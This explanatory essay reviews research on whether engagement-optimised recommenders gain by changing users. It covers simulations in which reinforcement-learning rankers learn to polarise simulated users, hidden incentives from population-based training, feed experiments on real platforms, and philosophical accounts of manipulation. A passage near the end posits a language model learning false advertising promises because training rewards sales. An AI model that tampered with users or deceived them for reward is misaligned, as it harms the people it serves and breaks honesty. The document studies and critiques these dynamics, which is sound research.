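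The last row applies the adaptation test. If we set the shift probability to zero, the experiment keeps the varied items instead, so this selection loop responds to how people can be changed. Kenton and colleagues argue that only a system that adapts like this counts as trying to influence something, rather than influencing it incidentally. But heating users is only a means to getting clicks. If heated users clicked inflammatory items no more often than neutral ones, the inflammatory variant would again get 4.5 clicks and lose, however many people it heated.

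An outsider could not tell from the experiment's two totals that anyone had changed. If about 55% of users had been heated from the start and nobody ever changed state, the inflammatory variant would also earn about 6.4 clicks per user. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at the order of the clicks. The average click rate rises from 0.45 at the first impression to 0.75 at the tenth if the items heat people, but stays at about 0.64 if those users were already heated.

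Albanie and colleagues describe companies that, during the 2016 US presidential election, found by trial and error that carefully targeted fake political stories drew many clicks. The companies then produced as many of these stories as they could. This shows that pursuing clicks can lead to harmful content even if no one has a theory of how to change readers. But the same doubt applies here, because the stories may have worked by finding people who already wanted to believe them.

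People can also change when the system has no use for the change. Suppose the myopic ranker shows neutral users an inflammatory item on one impression in ten, chosen at random, to keep its predictions up to date. Each impression then has a 2% chance of heating a neutral user, and after 100 impressions about 87% of users are heated. The ranker then shows heated users inflammatory items, because those now get the most clicks from them. But its rule for choosing items would be the same if the random items heated nobody.

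### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning program discovers that it can improve its score by changing its own inputs. They call the incentive to do this "present" if changing the inputs would improve the score. A present incentive is "revealed" if the program would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" otherwise. The program "pursues" the incentive if it does act on it. The distinction between revealed and pursued matters because a program may fail to exploit people only because it is small or has seen little data, and a larger version might succeed.

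Researchers built two small tests in which a program can gain later by doing worse now. In one, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, the program chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns half a point more per round than always defecting, but a program that considers only the current round should defect. Showing an inflammatory item has the same structure, since the system loses 0.05 clicks now and may gain more later.

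Ordinary myopic programs almost always ignored the later gain, as their designers would want. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many copies of the program learn side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the method slightly alters settings such as how fast each copy learns. With the outer loop, the programs often gave up an immediate gain for a later one, and they did so more when the population was large and the intervals were short. The outer loop scored each copy on the last round of the interval, so cooperating in the round before added a point to a copy's score. Selection therefore favored cooperation without any copy having to look ahead, much as the product experiment does its selecting in the ten-impression example.

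Even without an outer loop, making a program myopic wasn't always enough. A myopic version of Q-learning, the method used by the simulated sellers, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It experimented with only a tenth of its choices and otherwise mostly repeated its previous choice. Most rounds in which it cooperated therefore followed another round of cooperation. In those rounds it would have received the extra point whatever it chose, but it credited the point to its latest choice.

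Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping. It moves the programs between copies of the environment, so that a program which invests in one environment leaves the benefit to whichever program arrives next. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up with a small population and very short intervals.

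They also simulated a news feed, in which showing an article at the top makes users more interested in its topic and makes users who like it more likely to return. Users therefore change even without the outer loop, but adding it made both their tastes and the mix of users shift faster, and tastes shifted further overall. This effect appeared only above an accuracy of about 60%. Among programs that predicted poorly, the outer loop was associated with less change. Context swapping did not work well here.

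The ten-impression example suggests a possible reason. We can imitate swapping by tossing a coin before every impression to choose which variant serves the user. If heated users still click half of all varied items, inflammatory items now get 0.57 clicks per impression and varied ones 0.50, so the inflammatory variant still wins. Swapping divides the heated users between the variants, but they click more only when shown inflammatory items. In the small tests, by contrast, the next program got the extra point whatever it did. A product team that randomly reassigned users during an experiment would therefore weaken the incentive in our example without removing it.

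### Predicted clicks in place of real ones

Another suggested remedy, from Everitt and colleagues, is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A model of the user predicts the clicks from the opinions the user held before seeing the recommendation. Changing the user's opinions afterwards can't affect the reward, so the system seems to gain nothing by doing it.

Kenton and colleagues examined this proposal by drawing it as a graph. The user's initial opinion shapes the model, the system consults the model and recommends an item, and the item affects the user's later opinion. The score depends on the model and the item. The design looks safe because no arrow runs from the later opinion to the score.

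They then added the mechanism variables, which set how each part of the graph depends on the others. The important one is the rule that predicts the number of clicks from an item and a model of the user. In practice, engineers commonly fit this rule to data on past users, whose opinions also changed as they read. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would differ, and so would the rule fitted to it, and the system trained on that rule would recommend other items. How people change therefore indirectly affects what the system recommends. On this reading, the system adapts to how its recommendations influence people and so influences them in a goal-directed way, although its score never includes the present user's clicks.

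In the ten-impression example, suppose engineers fit a click predictor to the experiment's logs, which don't record whether a user was neutral or heated. The predictor estimates that people click inflammatory items with probability 0.64 and varied ones with probability 0.50. A myopic ranker that uses these estimates will show an inflammatory item to a new, neutral user, whose real probability of clicking it is only 0.45. If inflammatory items had never heated anyone, the estimate for them would have been 0.45, and the ranker would have picked a varied item. So the ranker's choice depends on how items change people, even though it ranks only for the next impression.

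Better information about each user would remove the mistake. A predictor that could distinguish neutral users from heated ones would give the right figure of 0.45. Engineers could also fit it only to first impressions, before the feed has affected anyone. But Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that if a system scored its recommendations by an outdated model of a user, someone who became interested in politics of their own accord would continue to see very little of it.

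Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust this method of reading incentives from a graph only when nothing in the graph influences any mechanism other than those for decisions. Here, as with the actor and the critic, inspecting each part's score would miss the system's influence on people.

### Simulated users who can be moved

Kasirzadeh and Evans defined "user tampering" for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Tampering is learnable if the system could raise its reward by influencing the user's preferences. The system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Setting the shift probability to zero gives the same comparison.

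The researchers tested the idea on five simulated users who each received 30 political items from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user at first clicked 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. In this simulation, seeing items from the opposing side made users with a political leaning more likely to click items from their own, up to a maximum click probability of 75%. They based this rule on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but greatly simplified it.

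A Q-learning program learned a strategy with three stages for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their leaning. In the next quarter it showed them mainly right-wing items, even though this got fewer clicks than it could have. For the rest of the session it showed them mainly left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, it chose items that matched their initial tastes. It also used the strategy on four users who were not in its training. If items could not change people, the middle stage would only lose clicks, so it is good evidence that the program had learned to use the items' effect on people.

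However, a crude alternative got a similar reward. It recommended the first ten items at random, then used only the source with the most clicks per item. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a safer strategy got about the same reward. The similar rewards may also mean that the incentive to tamper was weak. Or the alternative may have accidentally benefited from polarisation, since about a third of its random items would come from the opposing side.

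*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a point on a circle. Users in two regions of the circle choose less randomly, so a feed can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that suit what they expect the feed to offer.

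The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed under a feed that recommended at random. They used the random feed to approximate how people's tastes would change without a recommender. They then retrained both recommenders to do well on all three scores at once.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By tastes at the start | By tastes under a random feed |
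|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, retrained | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, retrained | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had almost no value by their original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. Retraining the long-term recommender reduced its engagement somewhat and kept its users' tastes much closer to what they had been. Similarly, in the ten-impression example, inflammatory items get 6.44 clicks when users change, but would get only 4.5 if users stayed the same.

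Carroll and colleagues also asked whether a platform could forecast such changes before releasing a recommender, since it cannot observe tastes directly. They trained a model on the choices in 7,500 simulated histories and used it to predict how each recommender would change people's tastes. The model overestimated the original long-term recommender's total over the three scores, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. But it correctly ranked the retrained version higher, with a predicted total of 14.87.

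A system may also gain by keeping people dissatisfied. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them. People unhappy with a cheating neighbour try to replace them with someone the recommender suggests, and the simulation measured engagement as the number of replacements. A recommender that always suggested cheats produced the most engagement, because a community of cooperators has no reason to look for new neighbours. Recommenders trained for engagement generally left the simulated society worse off than ones trained to promote cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally helped.

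### How strong is the incentive on a real platform?

In all these simulations, the researchers decided in advance that people could be influenced, and in which direction. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. So only experiments on real users can show how easily people change. The simulations show which designs would take advantage of such changes if they were possible, including some that look safe.

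A system's real influence on people may be too weak for it to gain by changing them. In the ten-impression example, the experiment keeps the inflammatory variant only if each item has more than about a 3.5% chance of making a neutral user heated. Below that, too few people change in time to make up for the clicks lost at the start. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), makes the more general point that a system whose outputs hardly affect people will probably have no incentive to change them.

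How long the experiment lasts matters as much as the strength of the influence. With the original 20% chance of a shift, inflammatory items overtake varied ones by the third impression. With a 1% chance, they are still behind after ten impressions and overtake only at the thirty-third. A short experiment would therefore miss a slow change that a longer one would reward. But a longer experiment might also record heated users leaving the platform, which would reduce the measured gain. A ranker that uses reinforcement learning may also optimize for later effects, however short the experiments are.

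The incentive can exist even if the shift is temporary. If every heated user calmed down after one impression, the inflammatory variant would still get more clicks, 5.03 compared with 5.00. Russell's claim is about people's preferences, but a system can also gain clicks from a passing mood, and the total number of clicks doesn't show whether it has changed people's preferences or only their mood.

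Noise in the data is a weaker objection for large platforms. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need only about two dozen users per variant to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 5.0 and 6.44 clicks. If the chance of a shift were 4%, just above the level at which inflammatory items start to win, it would need about 10,000 users per variant. That is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Noise matters more when a company tests many small changes at once, or when the effect builds up over months while users' lives also change for other reasons.

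A system may also have an incentive to change people and never act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that this can happen when the system has too little data, training or capacity, or when training settles on a fairly good solution and never finds a better one. Krueger and colleagues add that other ways of improving the score may be easier. For example, if better predictions would raise clicks by 10% and changing people would raise them by 1%, the system will mostly learn to predict better. In a selection loop, somebody also has to build the inflammatory variant before an experiment can keep it.

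A platform can't set the shift probability to zero for real people, but it can compare variants using only each user's first impression, before either variant has had time to change anyone. In the ten-impression example, the inflammatory variant loses this comparison but wins the full experiment. A company that saw this pattern in its own results would know that something about its users changed after the first impression, though the cause might be harmless, such as people getting used to a new layout.

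## Check what these systems have been shown to do to people

Simulations can't establish whether real feeds change people, so researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users and compared those users with others who kept the usual feed. They have measured what people saw, how they felt, what they believed and how they used the platform. A change in one of these doesn't establish a change in another. For example, a feed can show people angrier posts without leaving them angry an hour later, or keep them scrolling without changing their opinions.

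### How the experiments work

In the autumn of 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to test changes to its feeds during the US presidential election. Garcia (2023) called the collaboration remarkable in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*. In one experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. Another experiment removed reshared posts, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. A third showed people less from sources that shared their politics.

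Later teams worked without the platforms' help. Most asked people to install a browser extension, a small program that can copy or reorder a web page before the user sees it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked Twitter feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, then asked the person to rate them all. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to stay on one or the other.

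Two other teams designed their own rankings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down within X's ranked feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried five new rankings, each on three platforms at once.

| Study | People | Platform and period | Length | Feeds compared |
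|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 | Twitter, February 2023 | One survey, which people could repeat | Twitter's ranking and newest first |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | X, July to September 2023 | Seven weeks | X's ranking and newest first |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | X, summer 2024 | Ten days, the last seven with an altered feed | X's ranking, with and without hostile posts moved |
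| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Facebook, Reddit and X, September 2024 to February 2025 | Six months | The platforms' rankings and five new ones |

These four teams collected their own data, so no platform decided what they could see. But without the platforms' help, Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to rely on participants' reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and the browser extensions could not alter feeds in mobile apps. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund two of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested. All four studies recruited Americans, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

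The studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how far answers typically fall from the average. If someone in the middle of a group of 100 people moves up by 0.1 SD, they typically overtake about four others.

### What feeds show

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked with the newest tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow. On average, the ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. A taste for following angry accounts can't by itself explain these differences, because the newest tweets came from the accounts people followed. The results rely on participants' own ratings of the tweets, but the language model GPT-4 gave similar ratings.

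Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts in X's ranked and chronological feeds for several hundred people. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News outlets wrote 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists wrote 27% and 22%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. So the ranking favoured conservative posts compared with chronological order, but it still showed these people nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

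When the 2020 experiment switched people to a chronological feed, they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs. Facebook's ranking had therefore been reducing the number of political posts people saw, whereas X's ranking increased it in 2023. Both Facebook's and Twitter's rankings showed people more hostility than chronological order did.

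However, ranking can also influence the chronological feed it is compared with. People often follow accounts because a ranked feed once showed them, and the people who run those accounts may have learned to write posts that rank well. Both would make the two feeds more alike and the measured effect of ranking smaller.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking by engagement favours short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic human values each post on X expressed. Users then said how much each value mattered to them, and the researchers reordered their feeds to match. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the reordered feed from X's own, though less reliably when they adjusted many values at once.

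To compare the two orders, the researchers used a measure called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of posts in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Over 188 feeds, the average score was 0.06. Ignoring ties, X's ranking and the user's own values put 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% for a random order. A ranker that worked against people's values would score well below zero. This score suggests that X's ranking was mostly unrelated to users' values, as we would expect from a formula with no term for them, unless strong agreement in some feeds cancelled out strong disagreement in others.

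The study led by Epstein and Bernstein found that people tend to reply to posts that violate their values. Ranking posts by replies can therefore favour unwelcome posts, even if values aren't part of the formula.

### How people feel

The ranked tweets led readers to report more anger (by 0.27 SD), happiness and anxiety (0.12 SD each) and sadness (0.09 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety, because platforms test their rankings by whether people come back. The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

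The same readers also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, they rated the ranked tweets 0.06 SD higher overall, but the political ones 0.18 SD lower. At least for political tweets, people's reactions are a poor guide to what they say they want.

Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets each person most wanted from the 20 or so that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they reduced it without making the feed more one-sided. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might get different results, especially since Twitter's engagement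 ranking had supplied about half of these 20.

A feed's effect on mood can fade quickly. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, among them hostility to the other party and support for political violence. When they moved these posts down the feed, people answering short surveys within the feed reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. Moving the posts up raised both emotions by similar amounts. But a survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in either emotion. These results fit the possibility, raised earlier, that a platform could gain clicks from a passing mood without changing anyone's preferences.

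A feed that softens political hostility may also be less pleasant to use. People whose feeds used the new rankings from Stray and colleagues reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankings accounted for most of this, one that added news stories and one that showed posts contradicting stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts, possibly in place of posts people valued. Together, the five rankings had no detectable effect on well-being.

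### What people believe

The belief researchers have measured most often is affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

None of the three changes to Meta's feeds in 2020 had a detectable effect on affective polarisation. Every estimate was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.03. Garcia took the results to show that changing feed algorithms has limits as a way to reduce polarisation.

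Critics dispute the baseline, the ordinary feed that the experiments compared with their altered versions. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists worldwide changes to the feed's algorithm on 29 September and on 9, 12, 20 and 21 October 2020, as the election approached and all within a month of the experiments' start. If these changes made the ranked feed milder than usual, comparing it with the chronological feed would understate the effect of Facebook's normal ranking. The dates alone can't establish this, because they don't show the size or direction of each change's effect. Even if the critics are right, the experiment fairly compares the feeds people had that autumn, but we can't assume that the result holds for Facebook at other times.

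Later experiments did change how people felt about the other party. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The change was also about two degrees each way in the version that *Science* published in 2025. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers as saying that they removed nothing from anyone's feed.

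The five rankings from Stray and colleagues together reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, narrowing the gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. A person in the middle of a group of 100 would move past only one other person. This result is consistent with the 2020 experiments, because an effect this small is within their margin of error and could easily have gone undetected. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and three passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which an outcome with no real effect passes one time in 20. If the rankings had no real effects and the outcomes were independent, three or more would pass only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all three results, but it might explain one, and the evidence was weaker for polarisation than for time spent on X.

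Both teams compare their effects with the long rise in American polarisation. Stray and colleagues put the rise at about 0.6 degrees a year, so a change of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of it. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because polarisation is rising so slowly that it would take 50 years to increase by 30 degrees.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own ranking changed people's opinions about current issues, but they found no effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimated effect of switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one was close to zero, and precise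 enough to rule out a shift of about 0.12 SD in the liberal direction.

One explanation is that people follow accounts they find through the ranking and keep following them after they turn it off. Of those who switched the ranking on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The share of conservative accounts in the chronological feed was also about 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on. This could explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on opinions, since users had already spent years following accounts while it was on.

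The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. They were older, used X more often and were more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the results held up, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The change in opinion also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

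### What people do

Ranking keeps people on a platform. In the 2020 experiment, switching people to a chronological feed substantially reduced the time they spent on Facebook and Instagram. On X, 82% of people who turned on ranking used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

A platform's ranking doesn't necessarily keep people there for as long as possible. The new rankings tested by Stray and colleagues cut active time in desktop browsers by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. "X maximises time on the site" is therefore a poor prediction, at least for desktop browsers, because reordering the posts couldn't have increased the time if X's ranking had already maximised it. X's ranking may have a different goal, since its published formulas mostly add up predicted actions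 such as replies and reposts. X may also have tuned those formulas for phones.

It is less certain that hostility raises engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. On that evidence, ranking posts for engagement would promote political posts but would not favor the hostile ones among them. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which toxic content raised engagement. Piccardi and colleagues also had too few participants to rule out quite large effects. When they moved hostile posts up, people reshared 1.07% of posts instead of 0.52%, and even this doubling was not statistically significant.

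None of the teams found that a feed made people more willing to support violence. Stray and colleagues asked about this directly and saw no significant change.

### When the program writes the posts

A language model can write new posts, whereas a ranker can only choose among existing ones, so training a language model on sales, votes or users' approval might change the content itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes advertisements for a lamp that lasts five years. An honest advertisement sells the lamp to 10 readers in 100, and one that promises ten years sells it to 12. If training rewards sales regardless of truth, the model will learn to make the false promise even though nobody asked it to deceive.

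The adaptation test applies here too. If readers could check the promise immediately and refused to buy if it was false, the honest advertisement would sell more, and retraining should bring the model back to it. If the fully retrained model still promised ten years, we would need another explanation for the false promise, such as a habit from its earlier training.

When a second language model plays the buyers, researchers can still establish that training made the advertisements less truthful, because anyone can compare the text with the facts about the lamp. But the 20% gain in sales depends on how the simulated buyers respond, and real buyers might ignore the promise or return the lamp.

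### A common direction?

In the feed experiments, ranking affected what people saw more than it affected their feelings or opinions. It changed the anger in political tweets by 0.75 SD, the anger that readers of all tweets felt by 0.27 SD, and opinions on current issues by 0.12 SD. Its effect on affective polarisation was too small to detect. These figures come from different studies with different questions, so the comparison is rough. We would expect this pattern if a ranker picks posts for the reactions they get and any change in people is a by-product, but also if the system were trying to change people and doing it badly.

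Stuart Russell's version of the steering claim is more specific. If feeds push people towards political extremes to make their clicks more predictable, people who switch the ranking on should become more polarised or more attached to their party. Neither happened over seven weeks on X. Their opinions on current issues shifted towards conservative positions, rather than towards whichever extreme was closer. Elon Musk's ownership of X may not explain this direction, because Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

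In experiments across companies, ranking consistently increased use and tended to show people more hostile posts. Companies that each rank by engagement could produce these effects independently. Facebook's ranking reduced the amount of political content people saw while X's increased it, whereas a single system steering humanity ought to have a consistent aim on politics.

The experiments that most clearly changed people's feelings about the other party used rankings that researchers had designed. They are evidence that a feed can influence people, but not that platforms use this influence. No feed experiment described here tested whether a platform's ranker would choose different posts if posts could not change anyone.

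### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so the people who write posts had no reason to adapt. If a platform gave everyone the new feed, creators and politicians might write differently, and people's friends would share different things. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure the result of everyone adapting to everyone else, which economists call a general equilibrium.

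Suppose that before ranked feeds existed, 10% of political posts were hostile. Over several years, creators learn that hostility gets replies, and the share rises to 20% of the political posts people write. Researchers then compare a chronological feed, where 20% of political posts are hostile, with a ranked feed, where 22% are. The experiment correctly measures a 2-percentage-point effect of ranking on an individual user's feed, but the total effect on the population is 12 points.

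Suppose instead that creators ignored the ranking and a bitter election raised the share of hostile posts to 20%. The experiment would give the same result. The other 10 points could come from the ranking, the election or both, so the experiment's inability to measure them is no evidence that the ranking caused them. Even if the ranking did cause them, we could explain the increase by creators pursuing replies, without assuming that the whole system has a goal of its own.

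Effects on a whole population can also be smaller than effects on individuals. Standing up in a stadium gives one person a better view, but not if everybody does it. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone, because less polarised people would share posts that are less polarising and creators would have a reason to write constructively. That is plausible, but publishers might learn to make bait that the new ranking wrongly scores as constructive news.

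Other limits concern the people in the experiment. If someone scrolls mostly on a phone, an extension that alters only their desktop feed will have less effect than a change to both. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average change of 0.027 SD could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 100 moved by 2.7 SD and nobody else moved. Someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years may also not return to their earlier views after a few weeks without it.

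Platforms could measure some of these missing effects. To find out how creators respond, a platform could choose some at random and, for several months, stop counting predicted replies when it ranks their posts for any reader. If these creators then wrote fewer quarrelsome posts than the others, the reply weight would be changing what people write, and the size of the difference would indicate how much the experiments on readers had missed.

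## Decide whether it is manipulation, and who answers for it

A feed can change what people do without manipulating them, just as a weather forecast does when it leads them to carry umbrellas. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whether every influence in between counts as manipulation. For feeds, the hardest disagreement is over intent, because a ranking algorithm may keep people on the feed in a way that nobody at the company chose.

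### A feed that keeps people awake

It helps to have one case to try the definitions on. Mbioh, in *Beyond Possessive Agency*, gives a simplified TikTok scoring formula that became public through a New York Times investigation:

score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

This is a weighted sum of predicted actions like X's, where V is each weight and an added term, E, is the expected watching time. Platforms collect signals such as when someone is active and whether they finish a video.

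Suppose that only the time term counts (the numbers here are invented). A user has opened the app at 2 a.m. on three nights in a row. The model predicts that she will watch videos about frightening symptoms for 9 minutes and calm videos for 4, so the app shows the frightening ones first and she stays awake. Nobody at the company decided to target people with insomnia, and no input is labeled "insomnia". The prediction is based on logs in which people who were active at that hour, night after night, watched such videos for longer.

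### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum would not call the night feed manipulation, because the intention is missing. Carroll and colleagues quote their definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, under which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The feed meets the rest of the definition. Tiredness and worry are weaknesses, the ranker picks out the people who have them, and the user can't see that the hour affected what she was shown.

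Now suppose an analyst notices the pattern in March, and the managers keep it because watching time is up. The feed is the same in April as it was in February, but the managers have now decided to profit from sleeplessness. On this definition, whether the feed manipulates people can therefore depend on what the managers know and decide. Company documents matter so much on this view because they show who knew what, and when.

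Under a weaker requirement, what happened in February would also count as manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues also cite, holds that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. Managers who demanded more watching time and never checked where it came from would meet this requirement.

Evidence of a general intention is easier to find than evidence of a particular one. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said in 2017 that the people building it had asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. But Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, sees only a tenuous connection between such an intention and the actual influence on any one user. Parker's remark could support a charge of recklessness over the night feed, but it doesn't show that anybody chose to keep sleepless users awake.

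### Does it have to be hidden?

Suppose a newspaper explains how the night feed works. Our user reads the article and recognises herself, but still can't stop watching at 2 a.m. If manipulation has to be hidden, she is no longer being manipulated. Klenk rejects this conclusion in *(Online) Manipulation* and gives several cases of open manipulation. In one, a father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing but cancels anyway.

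Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about such cases. If influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, whether someone manipulates depends partly on how alert the other person is. The manipulation would disappear even if the target discovered it by luck. Victims who could have discovered it might seem to be at fault, and governments might prefer teaching the public about feeds to regulating the companies that run them.

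If manipulation required only an attempt at hidden influence, a manipulator who got caught would still have manipulated, which would avoid the problem of luck. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require success, as Klenk notes, and a night feed that nobody designed doesn't attempt to hide anything.

Carroll and colleagues defend the requirement of covertness differently. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But they also cite a definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. Our user can still close the app, so it is hard to see how reading a newspaper article could have turned manipulation into coercion. Her case seems to need a category for influence that people recognise, dislike and could in principle resist.

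### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative requires neither secrecy nor an intention to exploit anyone. In its original form, it requires that a manipulator aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Carelessness without that aim is not manipulation, so someone who absent-mindedly leaves a sad film playing has not manipulated the people who walk in and cry.

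Klenk first called this careless influence and later renamed it indifference, because manipulators often plan with great care. But they have no interest in showing people reasons, except when doing so works. On this account, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win elections is still manipulating them.

A ranker has no intentions, so the aim has to come from somewhere else. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk argues that an influence can be non-accidental even if no one intended it, as long as a function explains it. "YouTube's recommender wants you to stay" is then a metaphor, but it is supported by how the system works, since it optimises for engagement. In our earlier terms, the recommender is an as-if agent, because we can predict what it does from its stated goal.

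The night feed is manipulative by this standard. Its function is to keep people watching, and its formula has no term for whether they have any reason to watch. But the same formula also recommends a sourdough video to a keen baker at noon, and if indifference makes the night feed manipulative, it makes that recommendation manipulative too.

Klenk can accept this because he treats manipulation as morally neutral and judges separately whether it is wrong. He says that parents who steer small children without explaining themselves manipulate them, often permissibly. On this view, "the algorithm manipulates people" is easy to establish but isn't much of an accusation. It means that a ranker selects by effect, which we already knew from its formula. Klenk describes overbreadth as a remaining difficulty, though he is discussing systems that generate text and images.

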